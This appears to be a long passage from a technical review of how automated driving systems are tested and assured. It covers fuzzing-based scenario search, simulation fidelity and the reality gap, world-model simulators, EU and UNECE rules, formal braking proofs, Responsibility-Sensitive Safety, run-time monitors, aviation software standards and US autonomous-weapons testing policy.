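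The program runs a set of these scenarios in simulation and scores each by how close the vehicle came to colliding, getting stuck or failing to complete its journey. It keeps the scenarios with the worst outcomes, alters them slightly and runs them again. After 20,635 tests, the program had found 520 hazardous behaviours. Kim and colleagues reduced these to 156 distinct cases and then to 15 underlying causes. They fixed four of the causes, and the failures due to those four disappeared.

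The program found 520 failures in 20,635 tests, or 2.5%, but this is not Apollo's failure rate because the program kept returning to the scenarios that had looked most dangerous. The percentage therefore depends on how well the program searched, and a better search might find 1,000 failures in the same number of tests without Apollo being any more dangerous.

Some of the crashes that such programs find are not the tested system's fault. Li and colleagues collected several manual analyses of these crashes. Other vehicles were to blame in 151 of the 192 crashes found by AV-Fuzzer and 10 of the 31 found by DriveFuzz. In a third set of tests, where the other vehicles never changed speed, they caused all 1,109 crashes. An engineer who tried to fix every reported crash would spend much of the time on cases where the car had done nothing wrong.

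Neurohr and colleagues note that critical scenarios may form separate groups, with harmless ones in between. A search program that gradually makes scenarios more dangerous can therefore find one group and never reach another. Starting from many different points helps, but when the program stops finding new failures, the tester still cannot tell whether any are left.

Practitioners in the review by Song and colleagues judged 16 methods for generating dangerous scenarios. The table gives an example of each main type.

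| How the program creates danger | Practitioners' reaction |
|---|---|
| It combines and alters scenarios, holding the less important settings fixed | Highly useful for managing a growing collection of scenarios |
| It trains surrounding vehicles to create a risky position, then has them brake or change lanes | Highly relevant, because it shows how traffic and the system respond to each other |
| It generates video of a near miss from several camera angles | Promising, but hard to fit into existing tools |
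| It alters pixels in the camera images to disturb steering and acceleration | Doubts about whether a real camera would ever produce such images |

The practitioners' main concern was realism. One method puts a specially designed pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt to make the system drive unsafely. This looked artificial but turned out to be relevant, because they had seen similar problems with ordinary clothes, whose colours sometimes caused a system to miss a pedestrian partly or completely.

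### Selected tests against random ones

It seems obvious that chosen tests should improve safety more than random ones, since most random encounters are easy. Zhao and colleagues show that this is sometimes false. In their model, a system has a single fault, which engineers repair completely if any test reveals it. Let q be the probability that a random encounter triggers the fault. After t random tests, the expected probability of failure per scenario is

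q × (1 − q)^t

With selected tests, engineers run t_i tests of each scenario type i, and each has a probability d_i of revealing the fault. The expected probability of failure is then

q × (1 − d_1)^t_1 × (1 − d_2)^t_2 × … × (1 − d_n)^t_n

Suppose a company can run 10,000 tests and has a list of 100 scenario types. It can draw all the tests at random from real traffic, or run 100 of each type.

A system might have a fault that appears only when a trailer has come loose on the road ahead. If this type of scenario makes up one in 100,000 encounters and the system fails in 10% of such scenarios, the chance q that a random test reveals the fault is one in a million. The chance that 10,000 random tests reveal it is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. If the 10,000 tests are instead divided equally among 100 types of scenario, 100 of them involve a loose trailer, and the chance is 1 − 0.9^100, or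 more than 99.99%.

Merging makes up 20% of encounters. If a fault causes the system to fail in 0.1% of merges, q is one in 5,000. Random testing includes about 2,000 merges and has an 86% chance of finding the fault, while equal allocation includes only 100 and has about a 10% chance.

In both examples, the better method is the one that runs more tests of the faulty type. Equal allocation gives each type 1% of the tests, so it is better when the faulty type makes up less than 1% of encounters, and random testing is better when the faulty type is more common. If a fault is spread across all types, Zhao and colleagues find that selected tests are better only if each is more likely than a random encounter to trigger the fault.

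Real systems have many faults, so the next table covers a system with both of the faults above. It also adds a third plan that splits the tests evenly between the two methods.

| Plan for 10,000 tests | Chance of finding the trailer fault | Chance of finding the merging fault | Expected failures left, per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 1% | 86% | 28 |
| 100 of each type | over 99.99% | 10% | 181 |
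| 5,000 random, 50 of each type | 99.5% | 65% | 70 |

The system starts with 201 failures per million encounters, 200 of them in merging, so random testing removes far more of the risk, even though it almost always misses the trailer. If the two kinds of failure are equally severe, the company should test merging heavily. This would change if failures with trailers usually killed someone and failed merges usually ended in a scratched door, in which case the company should make sure to test the trailer. The split plan is a sensible compromise for a company that does not know which kind of fault it has.

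The model favors selected testing by assuming that the faulty type is on the list. If nobody thought of loose trailers, selected tests will never find that fault, while random testing still has its 1% chance. On the other hand, companies rarely give every type the same number of tests. A company that knows merging is common can run 2,000 merging tests and still keep a hundred for loose trailers.

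### Deciding when to stop

Betschinske and colleagues explain the statistical rule for when to stop a test drive in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a breakdown. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of harmful events and a level of confidence, and the failure-free formula gives the distance to drive. If a harmful event occurs before the end of that distance, the system fails the test, and the tester may not drive further to make up for it.

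A vehicle whose death rate is exactly at RAND's limit has a 5% chance of completing a test of 275 million miles without a death. If the tester responds to a single death by extending the test to 435 million miles, the distance RAND gives for a test that allows one death, the vehicle's overall probability of passing rises to 7.6%. Each further extension would raise it again.

Scenario-based testing has no comparable rule for when to stop. Engineers can stop when they have covered a list, when a search finds nothing new or when the money runs out, but none of these criteria measures the remaining risk. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on how much remaining risk assessors are willing to accept. That requires knowing how often each scenario occurs and, since most of the tests are simulated, having some measure of how far to trust the simulator. Betschinske and colleagues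 found that scenario-based testing has the potential to reduce road driving but needs further work before it is ready for this use.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked how companies decide when to stop testing. They interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Most of the companies were large vehicle manufacturers. No company had a single threshold for stopping. For individual stages of testing, interviewees compared results with requirements set in advance and looked at measures of performance and coverage. When the answer was still unclear, two interviewees relied partly on engineering experience.

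Two interviewees described testing the whole system until the data were "saturated". The company collects enough driving data to check that the vehicle keeps behaving as expected, then moves to the next stage. One company released its system in phases, each with a mileage target. This works well for common faults, but a fault that appears once in a million encounters has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100,000, and the data will look saturated until it does.

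Another interviewee treated certification tests as a minimum and human driving statistics as the higher standard for vehicles in service. One used a structured safety argument to organise the evidence, but still found it hard to define "safe enough" in the argument's main claim. Interviewees could add scenarios, for example by combining recorded traffic with generated cases, but they reported no established way to tell when they had enough scenarios or when the scenarios were realistic enough.

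Nine interviews cannot show how common each practice is. The researchers found seven of the interviewees through existing contacts, and relied on their accounts without inspecting the companies' tests. Still, the interviewees had little reason to make their methods sound less rigorous than they were. Two of them said that time and resources influenced how much testing their teams did, and that shortages could force a team to accept known limitations.

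## Whether simulation results hold in the world

Companies run most of their chosen scenarios in simulation, partly because they have no practical alternative. The search program that found Apollo's planning faults ran 20,635 tests. At ten minutes a run, a track crew would need 143 days of nonstop work to match that. Waymo (2026) reported billions of miles of simulated driving, far more than its fleet has driven on real roads. Two of the practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed at nine companies favoured moving tests into simulation because physical tests are expensive, slow and sometimes dangerous. One of them noted that software simulation cannot reveal hardware failures or delays, which still require tests with real components.

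*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real results, known as the *reality gap*. A simulator that is easier than the road creates false confidence, because the system passes tests it would fail in traffic. A simulator can also create false alarms, which lead engineers to investigate failures that would never happen in a real car. False confidence is far more dangerous because the fault stays in the vehicle.

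### What a simulator has to reproduce

In the cyclist scenario, a simulator has to generate what the car's sensors detect, calculate how the car moves when the software brakes, and model what the cyclist does.

The car's movement is the easiest of these to check. Engineers can send the same steering and braking commands to a real car and a simulated one, measure how far apart the two cars end up, and adjust the model.

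Sensors are harder to simulate, because a learned perception system may react to details of an image that a person would not notice. But engineers can photograph a real junction, build the same junction in the simulator and compare what the system detects in each. The Transport Systems Catapult's *Regulating and Accelerating Development of Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a report for the British government, suggested leaving simulated sensors to a later phase. Regulators would first test sensor processing at a physical proving ground and evaluate the driving system in a digital copy of such a site, and some physical testing would always remain.

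Other people's behaviour is the hardest thing to simulate, because a recording shows only how they reacted to what the car did. Suppose a cyclist crossed after a car slowed down. If new software brakes half a second later, the cyclist might stop instead, but the recording can't show whether that would happen. A simulator can only replay the cyclist's recorded path or use a model to predict what the cyclist would do.

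Simulators also tend to lack either realistic images or road users that react. According to *WorldOcc* (2026), which presents a new driving simulator, programs that rebuild recorded scenes produce realistic images but have no trainable model of other road users. Game-engine simulators such as Carla have road users that react but produce artificial images.

*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) checks how simulated drivers react by comparing the simulated behaviour of 1,715 vehicles with recordings, including how hard drivers brake or accelerate and how close they come to a collision. This can show that simulated drivers all give way too readily, but it evaluates them only as a group. The share of drivers who brake hard could match the recordings even if the wrong drivers are braking hard, such as those with plenty of room.

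### Three meanings of fidelity

A developer who reports high simulation fidelity may mean that simulated inputs look like real ones, that the driving system responds to both in the same way, or that simulated and real-world tests give the same estimate of risk. Any of these can be true without the others.

Simulated images can look very different from real ones without affecting whether the system passes. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports tests of a small camera-guided car. The simulated images of obstacles scored only 0.21 for similarity to real ones, on a scale where 1 means identical, yet on an easy track the car completed all five runs both in simulation and physically. Conversely, an image that looks convincing to a person can change the result if it lacks a faint edge that the detector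 relies on.

A system's risk can also differ between simulation and the real world even when it responds almost identically to real and simulated images. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which adapts published driving models to real vehicles, compared a system's plans for real camera images with its plans for generated versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of images. That is a good result for ordinary driving, but if stopping is essential in one image out of 1,000, all of those images could be among the 1% where the decisions differed. The other road users in these simulations follow recorded paths, so the comparison doesn't test how they would react to the vehicle.

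A simulated failure rate can match the real one by coincidence. Suppose a system fails in 1% of real scenarios because of glare, and in 1% of simulated ones because the simulator makes the tyres too slippery. If engineers then change the braking until the simulated failures disappear, the car will still fail in glare on the road.

### Comparing near-misses on the road and in simulation

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether risk estimates from simulation and the road agree. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points.

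The observed difference of 1.15 points is within that tolerance, but chance affects both rates. A rate p estimated from n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088

A normal distribution centred on −0.0115 with that standard deviation has about 83% of its probability between −0.02 and 0.02. This is less than 95%, so the simulator fails the check.

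In the example, the tester doubles the simulated runs to 4,000 and finds 102 near-misses, which raises the figure to 91%. Most of that improvement comes from a chance rise in the simulated rate to 2.55%. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited simulated runs would have raised the figure only to about 85%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. With 2,500 road scenarios and the same two rates, the simulator would pass.

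A simulation that underestimates near-misses by a third would pass a check that allows an error of two percentage points when the near-miss rate is about 3%. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in practice than absolute error, and that missing a real hazard is much worse than raising a false alarm. A stricter check could therefore set a tighter limit on underestimates.

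The engineers in the example then improve the simulator. The new version produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs and just passes. They run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That narrow interval accounts only for chance variation in the simulated runs. If the simulator is biased, more runs give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The accelerated tests in the last section have the same problem, because their weights correct for how often a scenario occurs but not for errors in how the simulator plays it out.

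Zhao and colleagues warn that the check becomes unreliable when failures are rare. A vehicle that fails once in a million scenarios has a 99.95% chance of completing 500 without a failure. If it has no failures in simulation either, both estimates are zero, so a simulator in which crashes were impossible would also pass. A tolerance of 0.02 would be 20,000 times the true failure rate, and the normal approximation would no longer be reasonable.

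Counting near-misses avoids some of this, but the tester then has to show that near-misses lead to crashes as often in the simulator as on the road. Zhao and colleagues conclude that testers need to combine the statistics with evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development, but they leave the method to future work.

### The same car, simulated and real

A more direct approach is to run the same driving system in a simulator and in the real world, then compare the results. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did this in *Mind the Gap!* with a small physical car and its digital twin, a detailed simulated copy. Important differences remained even though the copy was faithful. But some results carried over, and in other cases the system's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what the real car would do.

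The 2025 experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues also used a small car, on indoor tracks with stationary obstacles. They tested an end-to-end system that steers from camera images and a modular one that detects obstacles with a depth sensor. They added two mixed methods between pure simulation and fully real runs. In one, a real car drove while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

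| System and track | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
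| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced both false failures and false passes. On the hard track, an end-to-end system failed in simulation but drove the real course without a mistake, while a modular system passed in simulation but failed half of its real runs. In the unfamiliar room, an end-to-end system passed in simulation but failed every real run.

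To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave it the exact positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real car, so the failures came from perception. The simulated car also moved inaccurately, travelling 30% farther than the real one at the same throttle and turning left with a radius 45% too small. But when the system was given the obstacles' positions, the simulated and real paths were only about 0.25 metres apart.

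The samples are small. If the modular system's four failures on the hard track had been spread at random over the 16 simulated and real runs, there would have been about a 4% chance of all four happening in real runs. The test with exact positions makes chance a less likely explanation. The simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap between simulated and real results. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though of a different size. Nothing else on the track moved, so the experiment did not measure how much error comes from simulating other people.

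Adding virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced the real number of failures in every row. But this method needs a real car and a track, so a company cannot run it thousands of times overnight.

Few studies compare outcomes like these. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 measured differences in sensor data or perception and 96 measured driving behaviour, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions.

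### Simulators that learn from recordings

Some newer simulators learn how traffic looks and moves instead of relying on hand-built models. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, given what the car does. To use one as a simulator, developers feed each predicted image to the driving software, then feed the software's next action back into the model.

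Waymo generates both camera and laser sensor data with a world model it adapted from Genie 3, a general model by Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo wants to explore situations that its fleet has never directly observed. Simulation would be most useful for such situations, but Waymo has no recordings of them to check the results against.

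Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, explain how a world model can look right and still give a wrong result. It usually learns from recordings of human drivers, who seldom do anything reckless. If nearly everyone in the recordings brakes for cyclists, the model has little basis for predicting what happens when a faulty system doesn't. The model might show the cyclist stopping in time, and the system would pass the test. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions.

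One proposal defines five levels of evidence for world models. A model has to meet each level before it can reach the next, and its results count as safety evidence only at level 4.

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The video looks realistic and stays stable |
| 1 | Different actions by the car lead to correspondingly different results |
| 2 | The model responds correctly within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and refuses to run outside them |
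| 3 | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the driving system caused a failure |
| 4 | Within the stated conditions, results in simulation predict results in the world |

Level 3 matters because a crash inside a world model could be the fault of either the driving system or the world model. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models, lets a driving system steer through generated video and ends the run if the car collides or leaves the road. The system may have steered badly, or the model may have generated a road that bends in a way no real road does.

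Some developers have begun to publish the kind of evidence that level 4 requires. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of the company's driving software in its world model and in real vehicles. Both kinds of test ranked the versions in the same order for hazardous lane changes and for braking too late. The correlations had strengths of 0.88 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only six versions, though, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. A simulator could also rank the versions correctly but get their failure rates wrong, for example by showing half the true number of hazardous lane changes for every version. Engineers could use such a simulator to choose between versions, but an official could not use it to judge whether the best one is safe enough.

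Independent checks have been less extensive. Oefinger and colleagues applied only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2 to Vista and Epona. They said nobody had yet applied an established procedure for assessing safety-critical simulators to a world model that generates new scenes.

### What an authority examines

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a manufacturer that relies on simulation to document the simulation's credibility in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the handbook and decides under what conditions the simulator can support an approval.

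The handbook has to state which version of the simulator produced each result and show that the people who check and use the simulator are competent. It also describes the data used to build the simulator, its assumptions and its known limits. The manufacturer then has to look for errors in the code and vary the settings to find out which affect the results most. For the cyclist scenario, these might be the grip of the tyres and the brightness of the sun.

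Next, the manufacturer compares simulated results with real ones in a set of scenarios that covers as much of the operational design domain as possible. Suitable measures include how often the system detects an object, how the car's speed changes and when it begins to brake. The manufacturer also has to estimate the total uncertainty and, if necessary, add a safety margin. For example, if track tests show that the real car needs up to half a metre more to stop than the simulated one, a simulated run in which the car stops 30 centimetres from a cyclist should count as a failure.

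These requirements are sensible, but they leave a lot to the manufacturer. The regulation sets no figure for how closely simulation and reality must agree. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold, and has to justify them. The authority may run physical tests of its own but does not have to.

The manufacturer may also validate the sensor models and the vehicle model separately, without testing them together. The 2025 experiment suggests that this is risky. The simulated car's movement was visibly wrong but had little effect on the results, while errors in perception reversed them. Checking each part alone would not have shown which errors mattered. An authority could learn more by picking a few difficult scenarios itself and running the complete system through them in simulation and on a track, although a few runs would not reveal rare failures.

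Learned simulators fit these rules less well. The regulation expects the comparison scenarios to be good enough that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. Oefinger and colleagues argue that nobody should assume this of a world model beyond the conditions in its training data. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which accompanies the UN rules approved in June 2026, also covers the credibility of simulation. Oefinger and colleagues found that the most recent document from a standards body mentions world models as an emerging technology but gives no criteria for accepting their results. An authority that receives such results must therefore decide for itself what evidence to request.

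## Assurance by design: proof, run-time limits and certified development

A test shows only what a system did in one run. An engineer can instead design the system so that certain failures cannot happen, and prove it. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a design always meets a stated requirement, called its *specification*. Engineers can use such methods to prove useful things about parts of a self-driving car, but they cannot apply them to a whole car in traffic. NIST (2022) goes further on a web page about assured autonomy, saying that such methods "cannot be applied" to self-driving cars and similar systems in complex, rapidly changing environments.

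### A proof about braking

Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a parked van at distance d. Its brakes slow it at a rate B, so it needs v²/(2B) to stop. Every T seconds, a controller either brakes or lets the car accelerate at a rate of up to A. It allows acceleration only if

d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B)

The first two terms are the farthest the car can travel before the next check. The last is the distance it would then need to stop.

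The proof shows that the distance to the van never falls below the stopping distance, v²/(2B). If the car brakes over a distance x, its new speed v′ satisfies v′² = v² − 2Bx, so the stopping distance and the distance to the van both shrink by x. The rule allows the car to accelerate only if it will still have room to stop from the higher speed. So if the car has room to stop at one check, it also has room at the next, and a car that starts with enough room never hits the van.

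With braking (B) of 6 metres per second squared, acceleration (A) of 2 and a check every tenth of a second, a car at 36 km/h may accelerate only if the van is at least 9.7 metres away. The proof covers every starting speed and every sequence of braking and accelerating, which no number of test runs could do.

It also depends on several assumptions. The table shows what happens if one of them fails when the car is travelling at 36 km/h and is 8.3 metres from the van, the shortest distance from which it can stop.

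| Assumption | Example of a failure | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the van | Perception misses it | 36 km/h |
| The software reacts on time | It freezes for half a second | 28 km/h |
| The van stays where it is | It rolls 3 metres towards the car | 22 km/h |
| The brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared | Wet leaves reduce this to 4 | 21 km/h |
| The measured distance is not too long | The van is 2 metres closer than measured | 18 km/h |

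Engineers can allow for some of these failures by assuming weaker brakes or subtracting 2 metres from every measurement, but no margin helps if the car never detects a van. If the obstacle can move, the proof must also assume a limit on how it moves. For another car, that means assuming a limit on how badly its driver might drive.

### Mobileye's limits on other drivers

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such limits in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They thought society would expect driverless cars to cause one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles. They did not think simulation could replace those miles,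 because a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may be inaccurate for the next.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted that no car can avoid every accident, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. They therefore aimed for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their rules had to match how people understand a driver's legal duty of care, let the car make progress in traffic, and be simple enough to verify.

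For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst: the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min. If the distance falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once the response time is over.

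In the earlier example of two cars 5 metres apart, both at 100 km/h, the time to collision was infinite, but RSS would classify the situation as dangerous. The next table gives the distance RSS requires at that speed, assuming a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and a front car that can brake at 8 m/s². The traffic figures assume cars 5 metres long.

| Braking assumed for the rear car (m/s²) | Required distance | Time between cars | Cars per lane per hour |
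|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69 m | 2.5 s | 1,340 |
| 6 | 35 m | 1.3 s | 2,500 |
| 8 | 18 m | 0.6 s | 4,400 |

The proof is equally valid for every row, so it gives no basis for choosing one. An engineer has to find out how hard the car can brake on a wet road with worn tyres, and someone has to decide how much traffic flow to give up for a larger margin. Mobileye says on its website that regulators should make this choice. Its example is a residential street lined with parked cars. The safest car would drive very slowly in case a child on an electric bike rode out suddenly, but no human drives that slowly, because society accepts some risk in exchange for mobility.

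Even the distance required for the worst case may be too short if the front car hits a stationary lorry, because the collision would stop the car far more abruptly than brakes could.

Other criticisms concern the logic of the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS describes motion with equations but does not state its rules in formal logic, which leaves ambiguities and makes it impossible to derive the rules' consequences. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) restates the model with realistic delays and includes the theorem that a car that follows the policy "won't be held responsible for an accident". The model assigns responsibility based on what each car did after the situation became dangerous. With delays, two cars can identify different moments as the start of the danger, and it is not obvious that every accident has such a moment. The theorem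 also covers only blame as the model defines it, so a pedestrian could still be killed in a crash for which the car was not responsible.

Researchers have since extended the model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites work on swerving, uncertain perception and setting the parameters from recordings of ordinary drivers.

Even a perfect set of driving rules depends on knowing where the other cars are. Mobileye aims for no failures in its driving policy but accepts that perception will have an error rate. To keep that rate low, it uses one perception system based on cameras and another based on radar and laser sensors. If their failures are independent, each system can fail once in about 32,000 hours and both will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testing each system to that level takes about 95,000 hours by the failure-free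 formula, close to the 100,000 hours of recorded driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered sufficient.

This saving depends heavily on the two systems failing independently, and Butler and Finelli doubted that separately written programs would do so. If only one failure in a hundred affects both systems at once, they will fail together about once every 3 million hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows.

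### What cheaper proofs change

Proof used to take too much work for most software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof took about 20 person-years.

AI systems can now write long proofs that a small computer program can check step by step, so engineers do not have to trust the AI that found the proof. Finding the steps is most of the work, so automating it makes it practical to redo a proof after every software update, whereas a new road trial might take years.

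But the checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Suppose the specification requires that the car never hit an obstacle on its list of detected objects. A car that detects nothing satisfies this, and a checker would accept the proof. A car that never moves satisfies many other safety specifications. Someone who understands traffic still has to judge whether the specification describes what the public would want. Even a good specification can become wrong when conditions change. For example, an engineer could have proved that a number conversion was safe at the speeds of Ariane 4, but the same conversion destroyed the first Ariane 5, which flew faster.

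Writing the specification is especially difficult for learned perception. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks designed to advise pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. Each network received five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could write requirements in terms of them. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and nobody has a formula for which combinations represent a cyclist. Engineers can prove that small changes to one particular image do not alter the network's output, but this does not show that the network will correctly identify a cyclist in another image.

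### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers can also use a proof about a simple component to limit a complicated one. The braking proof does not depend on why the car accelerates, so a neural network can decide when to accelerate as long as a small program, the monitor, checks each proposed action against the distance rule. If the rule forbids the action, the monitor brakes instead. With this method, called *run-time assurance*, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the brakes and the switch between the two controllers, and they can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

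US Air Force F-16s already use this idea. Since 2014, they have carried a system that continually calculates an escape manoeuvre and compares its path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point from which the manoeuvre would clear the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, without having to determine whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted.

A road vehicle is harder to protect because it has no equally reliable map of moving obstacles. If the monitor uses the same list of objects as the planner and a pale truck is missing from the list, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. It discarded the record of her movement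 each time, so it failed to predict her path. A monitor that relied on those predictions would have had the same error.

A separate sensor would help, as long as it did not fail in the same conditions. Certified Control, a 2020 design, goes further by requiring the main controller to supply evidence that an action is safe. For example, the controller might have to show enough laser reflections from the road surface ahead to rule out an obstacle. If it missed a truck, it could not show those reflections, and the car would stop. But a wet road also reflects little laser light back to the sensor, so the car might stop unnecessarily.

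Unnecessary stops can be dangerous. If a monitor brakes hard by mistake once every 10,000 kilometres, a thousand cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day will make 20 such stops daily, some of them with another car close behind. The monitor also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but not for a car on a railway crossing. A monitor that checks only distances will not detect that the car has ignored a police officer's hand signal.

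### Aircraft: approving how software is made

Civil aviation has long relied on design evidence because its safety target is too strict to verify by testing. For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, require that a failure that would destroy the aircraft occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such a rate for hardware from the measured failure rates of its parts. They have no equivalent figures for mistakes in software, so regulators examine how companies develop it.

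The industry standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Developers must trace every piece of code to a requirement and test that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For example, if a warning should sound when an aircraft is both low and descending, they need at least three tests: one where the aircraft is both, one where it is only low, and one where it is only descending.

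These checks reveal little about a neural network, which has no written decisions to trace to a requirement. Its program repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input, so processing a single image can run nearly all the code and produce an almost perfect coverage score.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. The FAA can assess a fixed system as one version of a design, but a system that changes itself would need continuing assurance. The roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses and extending them as experience grows.

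EASA's 2024 concept paper gives more detailed guidance. It describes "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and measure performance on data the network has not seen. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

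Learning assurance cannot by itself reach aviation's strictest target. If a network makes no mistakes on a million independent test images, the failure-free formula supports only the claim that its error rate is below about three in a million. Developers who want to use learned components in critical roles will therefore probably need a conventional system that can limit or replace those components.

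A careful process also does not guarantee a good specification. The design of Boeing's 737 MAX allowed software to push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

### Weapons: testing against an adversary

An enemy can create the situations in which a weapon fails. Suppose a drone mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle in one encounter in a million because of an unusual pattern of shadows. That rate might be acceptable in ordinary use, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every ambulance. Failure rates weighted by how often each scenario occurs are then of little use, because the enemy controls how often the pattern appears.

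The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also analyse unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work and may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system.

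The directive combines testing with limits on what a weapon may do. If the weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. It must also be quick to reprogram if it behaves in unintended ways.

Unlike aviation rules, the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons sets no numerical failure rate. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while completing the mission. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive those reviews for urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases against incoming missiles.

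Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need the reviews, but it can be unclear whether a weapon fits that definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. If the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether they would still count as semi-autonomous if they searched for the individual tanks. The directive requires realistic testing for both kinds of weapon, but the results must go to the senior officials only if the weapon is autonomous.

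The policy is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was due in early September and was still pending in late July, when Just Security discussed it. The provisions described here come from the 2023 version.

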